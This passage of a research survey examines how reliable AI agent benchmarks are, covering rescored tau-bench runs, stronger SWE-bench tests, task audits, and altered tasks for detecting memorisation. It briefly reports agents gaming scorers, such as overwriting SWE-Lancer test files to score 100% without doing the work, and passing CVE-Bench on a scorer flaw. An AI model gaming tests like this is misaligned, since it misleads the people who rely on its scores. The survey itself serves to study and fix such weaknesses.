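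Contributors to τ-bench had already reported the side effect publicly. When Chen replayed the runs to correct the scores, all 33,402 recorded tool responses came out exactly the same, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and no run changed from a fail to a pass. The overall fall in success, from 94.3% to 65.5%, was uneven across the agents:

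| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The new leader is 1.2 points ahead of second place and the old leader was 0.3 points ahead, both well within chance. The drop in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score relative to Qwen3.7-Plus is clearer. It went from a near-tie for first place to 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 15.6 points. The corrected scores may still be too high, because the replay did not fix the lenient number matching.

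Chen then tried to use the checks on AppWorld and could not. The control that submits a reference solution needs the correct final state, which AppWorld builds only while running a task itself, and an outside program can't reconstruct that state from the logs. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Abrich did test AppWorld's scorer with planted faults, by running altered solutions through the benchmark's normal actions.

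### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

In one SWE-bench Verified task, an agent must change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the human-written fix converts it to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, and 25 patches that skip the conversion passed it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for gaps like this in all 500 tasks. Their system strengthens the tests in four steps:

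1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the human fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the human fix.
2. A program finds the lines of code connected to the fix, and the model writes tests for any that no test has run.
3. The model writes plausible but wrong patches that still pass the original tests.
4. Three model judgments decide by majority whether each patch is really wrong. The system adds tests to reject the wrong ones, and loosens any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the human fix.

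The top 30 agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. These rejections covered 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 points across all 30 agents and 14.36 points among the top five, although the ICML 2026 slides give 14.56 as the average for the top five.

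The wrong patches contributed much more than the search for untested lines. The first batch of generated tests rejected a patch on 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and using wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right, so covering more lines still leaves many faults undetected.

Harder tasks did not have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored 45.9%, the system strengthened the tests for 97 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the share of tasks strengthened may differ for the whole benchmark.

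UTBoost, the earlier system that exposed the seaborn patch, generates new tests and runs them on both the human fix and an agent's patch. If the results differ, two researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests were too weak. Yu and colleagues note that this requires a patch that has already passed the original tests, so UTBoost can't examine a task that no agent has solved. SWE-ABS needs only the human fix because it generates its own wrong patches.

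The table compares the two systems on the same 30 agents. The middle column leaves out 53 tasks on which the new SWE-ABS tests were at first too strict, and the last column includes those tasks with the repaired tests.

| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | SWE-ABS with the 53 tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | 10 | 206 | 251 |
| Patches rejected, out of 11,041 | 105 | 1,683 | 2,184 |
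| Average drop in score | 0.7 points | 11.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Agents that changed rank, out of 30 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| Correlation between old and new ranks | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but many had almost the same score, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. UTBoost moved 24 of them with an average drop of less than a point. The correlation of 0.82 is a better summary than the number of agents that moved, and it shows that the stronger tests changed the order considerably but kept much of it intact.

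Some of SWE-ABS's advantage may come from using a newer language model, GPT-5, where UTBoost used GPT-4o. SWE-ABS cost more per task ($2.50 versus $1.60) but less for each task it strengthened (about $5 versus $80).

### Do stronger tests reject valid work?

The 53 tasks in SWE-ABS show how a stronger test can go wrong. In one, pytest, a tool for running software tests, crashed when it tried to display certain data. The human fix shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, which the issue did not require. A generated test then enforced that limit, so it would reject a correct fix that displayed more.

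Yu, Cao and colleagues found these tests by checking all 500 tasks by hand, then repaired them. They call 53 out of 500 a false-fail rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with a faulty new test. The share of valid patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower. Even without those tasks, the new tests rejected 15% of the patches that had passed, so over-strict tests of this kind cannot explain most of the drop.

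They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Nearly half had faulty logic, and about a third fixed only part of the problem. This supports their conclusion that most of the rejections were right. However, they had no category for patches that were rejected by mistake.

Other generated tests reject far more valid work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on about 82,600 patches from earlier attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. No agent wrote tests that judged every patch correctly for more than 9.2% of tasks.

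A drop in scores alone therefore does not show that new tests are better. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are correct. Tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates would pass about 30 of the correct patches and 5 of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 35%. Someone who saw only the drop from the original pass rate might conclude that the old tests were much too lenient, even though the new tests were failing half the correct patches.

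Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so some of those patches may be wrong. They removed tasks with visibly weak tests to limit this problem, but the official and generated tests still differ on some tasks. In a task about the web server Caddy, only the official tests check the order of some network addresses, and only a generated test requires an error message for an empty setting. The issue mentions neither requirement.

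Official tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of 102 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 75 of which needed changes because their tests enforced details the tasks had not specified.

Running an alternative solution shows more reliably whether a test is too strict than reading the test does. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit that counts a test as too strict only if it rejects an alternative fix when run. People or models still have to judge whether the alternative is valid, and their judgment depends on the rule they use. In *Decided or Open?* (2026), annotators using a strict rule rejected 13 of 30 patches that earlier work had labelled correct. Several of the rejected patches differed from the accepted fix only in the wording of an error message or the order of a calculation.

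A team that strengthens its tests should therefore decide in advance what counts as a valid solution, then publish the share of wrong solutions the tests reject and the share of valid solutions they accept.

### Planted faults and unknown ones

A scorer that detects 95% of planted faults may detect a much smaller share of the faults in real submissions, because the percentage depends on which faults the tester thought to plant. Adding a hundred obvious faults would raise the percentage without improving the scorer. The percentage would be a sound estimate of the detection rate for real faults only if the planted faults resembled a random sample of real ones, and a tester can't sample faults that nobody has found.

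The checks in Chen's study detected 54 of 57 planted defects (95%) but missed the lenient number matching that was already in the τ-bench scorer. Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so the same oversight could affect both. Chen states that the results are not a detection rate for unknown defects.

The evidence is much stronger when a scorer misses a fault. If the scorer passes altered work that someone has confirmed is wrong, even once, that proves it can miss a failure and gives its maintainers a specific case to fix. Planted faults are also useful for comparing two versions of a scorer, as long as both are tested on the same faults and neither has been tuned to catch them. Bhadra had revised the tests for ten tasks specifically to reach the 95% minimum, but seven fell below it once he corrected his counting method.

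A team can make its planted faults more realistic by including every real scoring error it finds and having someone who did not write the scorer choose the rest. To estimate how often the scorer is wrong in ordinary use, the team also needs experts to label a random sample of real submissions, as it would for a model judge.

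## How well do audits find broken tasks?

An audit looks for errors that a benchmark already contains, whereas planted faults show which errors a scorer can miss. The auditors may be engineers, language models or both, and they usually review tasks one at a time. They make mistakes, so a claim such as "30% of tasks are broken" is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how many defects they miss and how many of their reports are wrong.

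### What an auditor compares

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as four parts that have to agree: the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the scoring code. Each part can look sensible by itself even when it conflicts with another. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another instruction asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring code searches for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

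Tests that are too strict reject correct work. One Django issue is about a date form that crashes when someone enters a very large year. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* points out that the test accepts only a fix that returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. An auditor could also call this a missing requirement, since adding the detail to the instruction would make the test fair.

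Tests that are too weak accept incomplete work. For example, one task asks for a new cache in flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the task's tests check only the error handling, so a cache that stores nothing would pass.

Sometimes the expected answer is wrong or depends on a hidden choice. In one task from BixBench, a set of bioinformatics questions, the reference solution drops two samples, a step not stated in the question. An agent that analyses all the data, as instructed, may get a different answer. The environment can also be broken. One container lacked a program that a test needed, so the test never ran, and the harness counted this as a failure.

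### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. The tests enforced details of one particular fix in 35.5% of the problems and checked for functions that the description left out in 18.8%, while the other 5.1% had different faults. One set of tests imports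 a function called "get_annotation", which the problem doesn't name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test can run.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard to pass, so the 59.4% defect rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500. It did not cover the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests are therefore unlikely to reject most correct solutions, but they may accept wrong ones.

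OpenAI also found signs of contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter named "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Tests with unstated requirements can therefore fail an agent that works only from the description but pass one that has seen the original fix in training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

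Five months later, it published an audit of Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes these stages:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks. It flagged 286.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code and environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
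3. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, five engineers examined each one. They identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most on weak tests. Engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

A model can still pass a task counted as broken. The best score on Pro had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Excluding the 249 broken tasks leaves 482, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated detail, remembered the fix, found the fix online or benefited from a weak test.

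Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If 5% of those are broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 37%, and if 20% are, it rises to 46%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have narrowed this range. For example, if the engineers had found no faults in a sample of 60, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

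The engineers' error rate is also unknown. No flagged task had "not broken" as its most common verdict, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that people who see only suspicious tasks tend to find fault. Including some tasks known to be sound would have tested this, just as known-answer controls test a scorer.

Outsiders can't easily check the result of OpenAI's audit either. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing its finding without the labels for individual tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excluded 113 Pro tasks as faulty, accepting only published evidence about specific tasks. OpenAI's audit supplied that evidence for just one of them.

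### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a language model all four parts of a task in one prompt. The model checks the parts against each other, merges any problems that a single repair would fix, and cites evidence for each finding. An expert then decides which findings are right.

BenchGuard's audit of ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. That is good evidence that the tool finds real defects, but it doesn't measure the tool's *recall*, the share of all real defects that it finds. Measuring recall would require also counting any defects the audit missed.

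BixBench provides a better test because experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together found 20 (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%), so a team that runs only one model should not expect to find 83.3%.

Together, the five audits of the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort through the 272 that did not match an expert revision, and they found five further problems that looked real. One was the pair of dropped samples, which all five models had flagged and the experts had missed.

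### How far to trust a rate of 25.7%

The largest audit so far, reported in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An agent called Auto Benchmark Audit inspected the files for each task. The test was whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given the prompt, could reliably produce work that the scorer would accept. The agent recorded a major issue if the prompt, environment or scoring made that almost impossible.

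It reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The table shows how well the auditor did when Wang and colleagues compared its findings with other evidence. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are right. The figures in brackets also count partial matches, where the auditor found the right area but not the exact problem.

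| Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| Expert revisions to BixBench | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| Confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| Human review of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | Not measured | 73% (91%) |
| Human review of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified | Not measured | 92% (96%) |

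The first three precision figures are probably too low, because a real defect counts as a false positive if it was not already on the list. The human reviews avoid this problem. If 73% of the flagged tasks really have major issues, the share of tasks with such issues falls from 25.7% to about 19%. If the auditor also misses a third of these tasks, the true share is about 28%. The false positives and missed tasks roughly cancel out, so a quarter is a plausible estimate for this collection.

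The estimate is still rough. The precision figures count findings, and a task can have several. The Terminal-Bench recall comes from a version of the auditor that also read records of agents' runs, while the 25.7% comes from a version that read only the task files. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, the simpler version marked as major only about half of the tasks that the fuller version did.

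The share of tasks with major issues also varies widely across the 168 benchmarks, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. The auditor found major issues in 2.5% of tasks in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in 27% of a sample of tasks from Humanity's Last Exam.

The 42.2% rate for safety and alignment has much weaker support than the overall rate. None of the 12 benchmarks in the human review was a safety benchmark, and five of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about 60% of the flagged tasks. In one, PrefCleanBench, the auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks. Either the whole benchmark shares one fault or the auditor misunderstood its design, and an expert could probably find out which by reading a few tasks. The 42.2% rate is a good reason to examine safety benchmarks closely, but it does not establish that two-fifths of their tasks are broken.

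An auditor's precision also depends on how common broken tasks are. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* presents an auditor that looks only for overly strict tests and flags a task when two language models agree. On labelled tasks, it caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. At those rates, 86% of its flags would be right on a benchmark where 22% of tasks have overly strict tests, but only 30% would be right where 2% do. Flags therefore become less reliable as a benchmark's broken tasks are fixed.

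### The same tasks, different rates

Several groups have audited the same two benchmarks and reported very different rates.

| Audit | What it counts | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, task files only | Major issues | 4% | 12% |
| OpenAI | Faults confirmed among preselected tasks | 16% | 27% to 34% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that are too strict | 23% | 35% |
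| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | Not audited | 66% |

Much of the difference comes from what the auditors count. Dan and colleagues work mainly at Scale AI, which created Pro. Their 66% amounts to 480 tasks, and for 228 of these the only task-specific repair was to the scoring software or the environment, such as running fewer unrelated tests. Wang and colleagues reserve "major" for problems that expertise can't overcome, so an unstated name might not qualify, since a developer who knows the project well might guess it.

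Different definitions don't fully explain why the audits disagree, because *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* looks for a narrower kind of fault than OpenAI did and still flags more tasks. It validated its method on clear cases and had no sound Pro tasks for measuring false alarms, so its 35% figure is less certain than its 23% figure. A reader who sees only one of these audits could conclude that Pro is mostly sound or mostly defective, depending on which one.

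### A checklist for the whole benchmark

A checklist can reveal faults in a benchmark's general design without a review of every task. Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, for example whether the harness removes old data between tasks and hides the answers from the agent. The second covers outcome validity, such as whether the scorer accepts equivalent answers. The third covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known weaknesses.

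Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then measured the effects of these flaws in experiments. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench tested programs on inputs with different values but never different shapes or layouts, which inflated its rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

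They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause by sending it a "SLEEP" command. The scorer searched the database log for that word, so an agent passed even if the command never ran. This flaw had inflated measured performance by 32.5 points.

Makers of new benchmarks now use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that a separate agent calculates every score on hidden data, and acknowledges that the benchmark has no results from human researchers for comparison. Self-assessment takes little effort, but benchmark makers may not notice their own assumptions. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a solution come to see their own choices as obvious, which would explain why unstated requirements remain after so many reviews. A checklist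 also won't find a wrong answer in one task out of 500, and it doesn't replace trying to break the harness, as BenchJack does.

### Reviewing only the failures

Auditors often start with the tasks that good models fail. This is an efficient way to find overly strict tests, which reject correct solutions, but it can miss weak tests that let incorrect solutions pass. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, mostly ones that agents were passing. An audit limited to failures would remove false fails but leave these false passes in place, so its repairs could only raise scores.

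Dan and colleagues combined two methods on Pro. In one, a language model compared the text of each task's instruction, reference solution and list of tests, and a person reviewed its reports. In the other, a model read agents' failed runs and judged whether the agent or the task caused the failure. The first method flagged 161 tasks. The second flagged 54, including 39 that the first had missed. In one of those 39, agents followed the instruction to fall back on a folder's name and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". This kind of mismatch is easier to see after a capable agent has followed the instruction and failed.

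Engineers then checked all 200 flagged tasks and found that 45 had been flagged wrongly. The audits also missed many problems. Dan and colleagues eventually repaired 119 tasks by adding a requirement that the instructions had left out. Confirmed flags led to only 25 of those repairs, and a final review of the whole benchmark led to the other 94.

A team with limited time could review all the tasks that its best models fail, plus a random sample of those they pass. It should report the two defect rates separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many tasks it reviewed from each group.

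### Auditors with the same blind spots

A language model auditing a task may accept an unstated requirement as obvious because its own solution would meet it. If the systems under test also meet it, neither the audit nor the scores reveal the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* found four such cases among tasks that its researchers had labelled as sound. The tests required a particular order, message or data structure. Nearly every leading agent happened to choose it, but a person who made another reasonable choice would fail.

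The models used in an audit can also affect which faults get repaired. Dan and colleagues used only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in their audit of failed runs. If a test rejected a reasonable solution from Gemini but accepted the ones from Claude and GPT, that audit would not flag it. Scores on the revised benchmark don't show a clear benefit to the models used in the audit. Opus 5 led with 99.4%, but Kimi K3, which took no part in the audit, scored 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%.

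The BenchGuard results show that auditor models from different companies make some different mistakes. Accepting a finding from any model raises recall but produces more false alarms. Requiring models to agree lowers both recall and the number of false alarms. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks, compared with 4% when Claude Opus 5.5 also had to agree. Neither method finds a defect that every model overlooks.

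*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also checked its flags by running code. It had Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tasks, then rescored 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Some would have passed just because the tests were weaker, so the paper also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, but Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also made the repairs, and some of the patches that now pass may still be wrong.

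Dan and colleagues had people do a similar check. After someone edited an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The review was slow, taking their engineers 404 hours, but this check directly tests whether the instruction gives a competent person enough information.

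### Does removing flagged tasks favour some systems?

Removing flagged tasks nearly always raises scores, because agents fail them so often. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks flagged in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* and 88% of the rest. Higher scores after removal are therefore weak evidence that an audit was right, since removing hard but fair tasks would also raise them.

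Removing flawed tasks can change rankings if some systems gain more than others. Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor issue and recalculated two leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, the new top 15 gained between 10.7 and 13.2 points, and the first three kept their places. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gains ranged from 5.7 to 14.8 points. One system rose from seventh to second, and another fell from fifth to twelfth. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because Terminal-Bench 2 has so few tasks.

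Removing the flagged tasks lowers a system's score relative to others if it had passed unusually many of them. It may have passed them through skill, such as working out an unstated detail from the surrounding code, or through contamination, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the "edit_only" parameter. Removal takes away deserved credit only if the system used skill, and we can't tell from the scores whether it did.

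Repairing tasks can also change the gap between systems. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) scored the same patches with old and new tests on 63 programming tasks whose tests had changed but whose instructions had not. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate rose by 38.1 points, while a smaller Qwen model's rose by 15.8 points, from 15.2% to 31.0%. The most likely explanation is that the stronger model had written more correct patches for the old tests to reject, so the faulty tests had hidden part of its lead.

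Ganhotra recommends publishing the audit results and the score on the full benchmark alongside the score on any cleaner subset. The team should also settle the list of excluded tasks before calculating the new scores. Audits of Pro have flagged between 12% and 66% of its tasks, so a company that saw the scores first could choose whichever defensible list ranked its own model first.

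## What do altered and freshly generated tasks reveal?

An audit can repair a benchmark's existing tasks, but it can't show whether a system that passes them would pass others. To test this, researchers change a task slightly, or write a new one of the same kind, and check whether the system still succeeds. This can reveal that a model's success depends on the original tasks, even if the model never recites a test item. But a drop in score may also mean that the new tasks are harder or that their scorer is wrong, so the comparison needs controls.

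### Six ways to make a new task

Suppose a benchmark asks an agent to add up the receipts in a folder and save the total in a file called "Total.txt". Researchers could change the task in six ways.

| Change | Example | What a pass on the new task suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The instruction says "sum" instead of "add up" | The agent doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| New values in a template | The receipts show different amounts | The agent works out the answer instead of recalling it |
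| Changed starting state | One receipt is in a subfolder | The agent looks at the files instead of repeating familiar steps |
| Changed requirement | The file must be called "total.txt" | The agent follows the current instruction, even if it knows the old one |
| Newly written replica | Another author writes a similar task about hotel bills | The ability extends to other tasks of the same kind |
| Task dated after training | Someone creates the task after the model's training ended | The agent can succeed without having trained on the task |

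Rewording a task changes its difficulty least, so a drop in score is easier to interpret. But a model that has memorised the answer may still pass. Replicas and recent tasks are better tests of general ability, but they may be easier or harder than the originals. To measure cheating, researchers can also alter tasks so that no honest pass is possible, as *ImpossibleBench* did.

### Checking one answer against another

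An altered task can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. In *metamorphic testing*, a tester runs a program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the relation they must have.

Suppose an agent has to total 3,000 receipts in a folder, and nobody has ever added them up. The tester runs the agent once, then again on a copy of the folder with the files renamed and reordered. These changes don't affect the correct total, so if the agent reports $48,210 the first time and $47,985 the second, at least one answer is wrong.

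Matching totals are weaker evidence, because the agent may skip the same receipts both times. The tester might catch this with a different relation, which is that removing a $40 receipt should lower the total by $40. If the agent has been skipping that receipt, the total will stay the same.

The method also works on scorers. Chen's check that a verdict doesn't depend on the order of scoring is one example.

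### Designing a fair comparison

To measure how much a system depends on the original tasks, a team can take these steps:

1. Alter each task and record exactly what changed.
2. Update the reference solution and the scorer. Confirm that the scorer passes the new reference and fails an empty submission. If the old solution breaks a new requirement, the scorer must fail that too.
3. Run every system on both versions, with the same scaffold, computing resources, time limits and number of attempts.
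4. Compare the results task by task.
5. Include at least one system that can't have seen the originals.

The second step matters because an alteration can easily break a task. A template about sharing sweets may produce an answer of 3.4 sweets per child, or a new requirement may contradict a sentence left over from the old instruction. Every system then fails, and the drop in scores looks like overfitting.

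*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes strict checks on the scorers for 100 newly written coding tasks. Before release, each scorer had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that had no effect. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches, all of which the scorer must classify correctly.

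Comparing results task by task makes a real drop easier to detect. Suppose a system attempts both versions of 100 tasks, once each. It passes both versions of 60 tasks, only the original version of 18, only the altered version of 6, and neither version of 16. Its score falls from 78% to 66%. Comparing only the two totals gives a 95% margin of about 12 points, so chance could barely explain the 12-point drop. Comparing the pairs reduces the margin to about 9 points, because only the 24 tasks with different results add to the uncertainty.

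Pairing can't separate the effect of having seen the originals from the effect of harder tasks. For that, the team needs an unexposed system, such as a model whose training ended before anyone published the originals. Its drop estimates how much harder the altered tasks are:

effect of exposure ≈ drop of the tested system − drop of the unexposed system

If the tested system's score falls by 12 points and the unexposed system's falls by 9, exposure accounts for only about 3 points of the drop. This holds only if the extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if the unexposed system is much weaker. A system that passes only 10% of the original tasks can't fall by more than 10 points.

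Benchmark makers who plan ahead don't need an unexposed system. They can write two versions of every task, publish one at random, and keep the other secret. The published and secret versions are equally hard on average, so if later models do better on the published ones, exposure is the likely reason.

Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their tasks and held back 76. If they chose the 24 at random, comparing scores on the two groups would give a rough version of this test. But with so few published tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 12 points.

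### What MaxxBench can and can't show

Lo and Lo released MaxxBench in October 2026. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Epoch AI notes that the DeepSWE tasks were new and that their solutions never went into the projects' own code, so a model can't have learned them from a project's history. A model could still have trained on the published DeepSWE benchmark.

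Lo and Lo reported that small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. In November, the GAIR researchers repeated the comparison with two models (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*).

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

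The researchers ran both versions in the same local harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Variation between runs gives each drop a standard error of at most about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. They conclude that success on the original tasks does not fully carry over to the altered ones, and that frontier models may overfit to particular benchmarks.

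The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. If the alterations only added one more requirement, and each model met it 82% of the time, DeepSeek would score 62.2% and Kimi 68.7% without any overfitting. Both figures are within a point of the actual results. The 2.5-point difference between the models' drops is also too small to show that Kimi depends more on the originals, since the standard error of that difference could be as high as 6 points.

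Testing a model from 2025 would help to settle the question, because DeepSWE came out in 2026 and the model can't have trained on it. An open-weight model would be easy to run in the same harness, though it would need to pass a reasonable share of the original tasks.

The team could also score the failed attempts with the old tests. If an attempt passes them, the agent did the original task. This could be a sign of memory, though an agent that has never seen the task may also overlook a line about filenames. The unexposed system's results would show how often that happens.

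Researchers can also remove information that an honest solver would need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The 53% shows how often a model can guess the file from the issue alone. Memory of the benchmark could explain the 23-point gap, but so could general familiarity with the projects, because SWE-bench uses some of the most popular ones in Python.

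### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

Two 2024 studies started much of the current debate. Both used GSM8K, a school arithmetic test on which many models were scoring above 90%.

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

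The leading models lost very little accuracy on GSM1k, and even the models that lost the most could still solve many problems they had never seen. The leading models' small losses are also some evidence that GSM1k is not much harder than GSM8k, though models that already get nearly everything right might lose little accuracy even if it were modestly harder.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. In a separate test, adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the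 models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

Mirzadeh and colleagues presented a gap of about 12 points between one model's best and worst test-set scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) disputes their statistics. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question sets would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points through luck alone.

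Chance is less likely to explain why most models did better on the originals. However, every model took the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to have easier numbers, all the models would score higher. Contamination would produce the same pattern. The results with irrelevant remarks added are stronger evidence of a real weakness, but adding remarks tests whether a model can ignore a distraction, which has little to do with whether it memorised the original problem.

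Differences in arithmetic are less of a concern when the problems are very simple. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses natural variations of such problems to look for weaknesses. In the best-known problem, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one. If a model succeeds when Alice has three sisters and fails when she has four, harder arithmetic is not a plausible reason.

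### Replacing the test on a schedule

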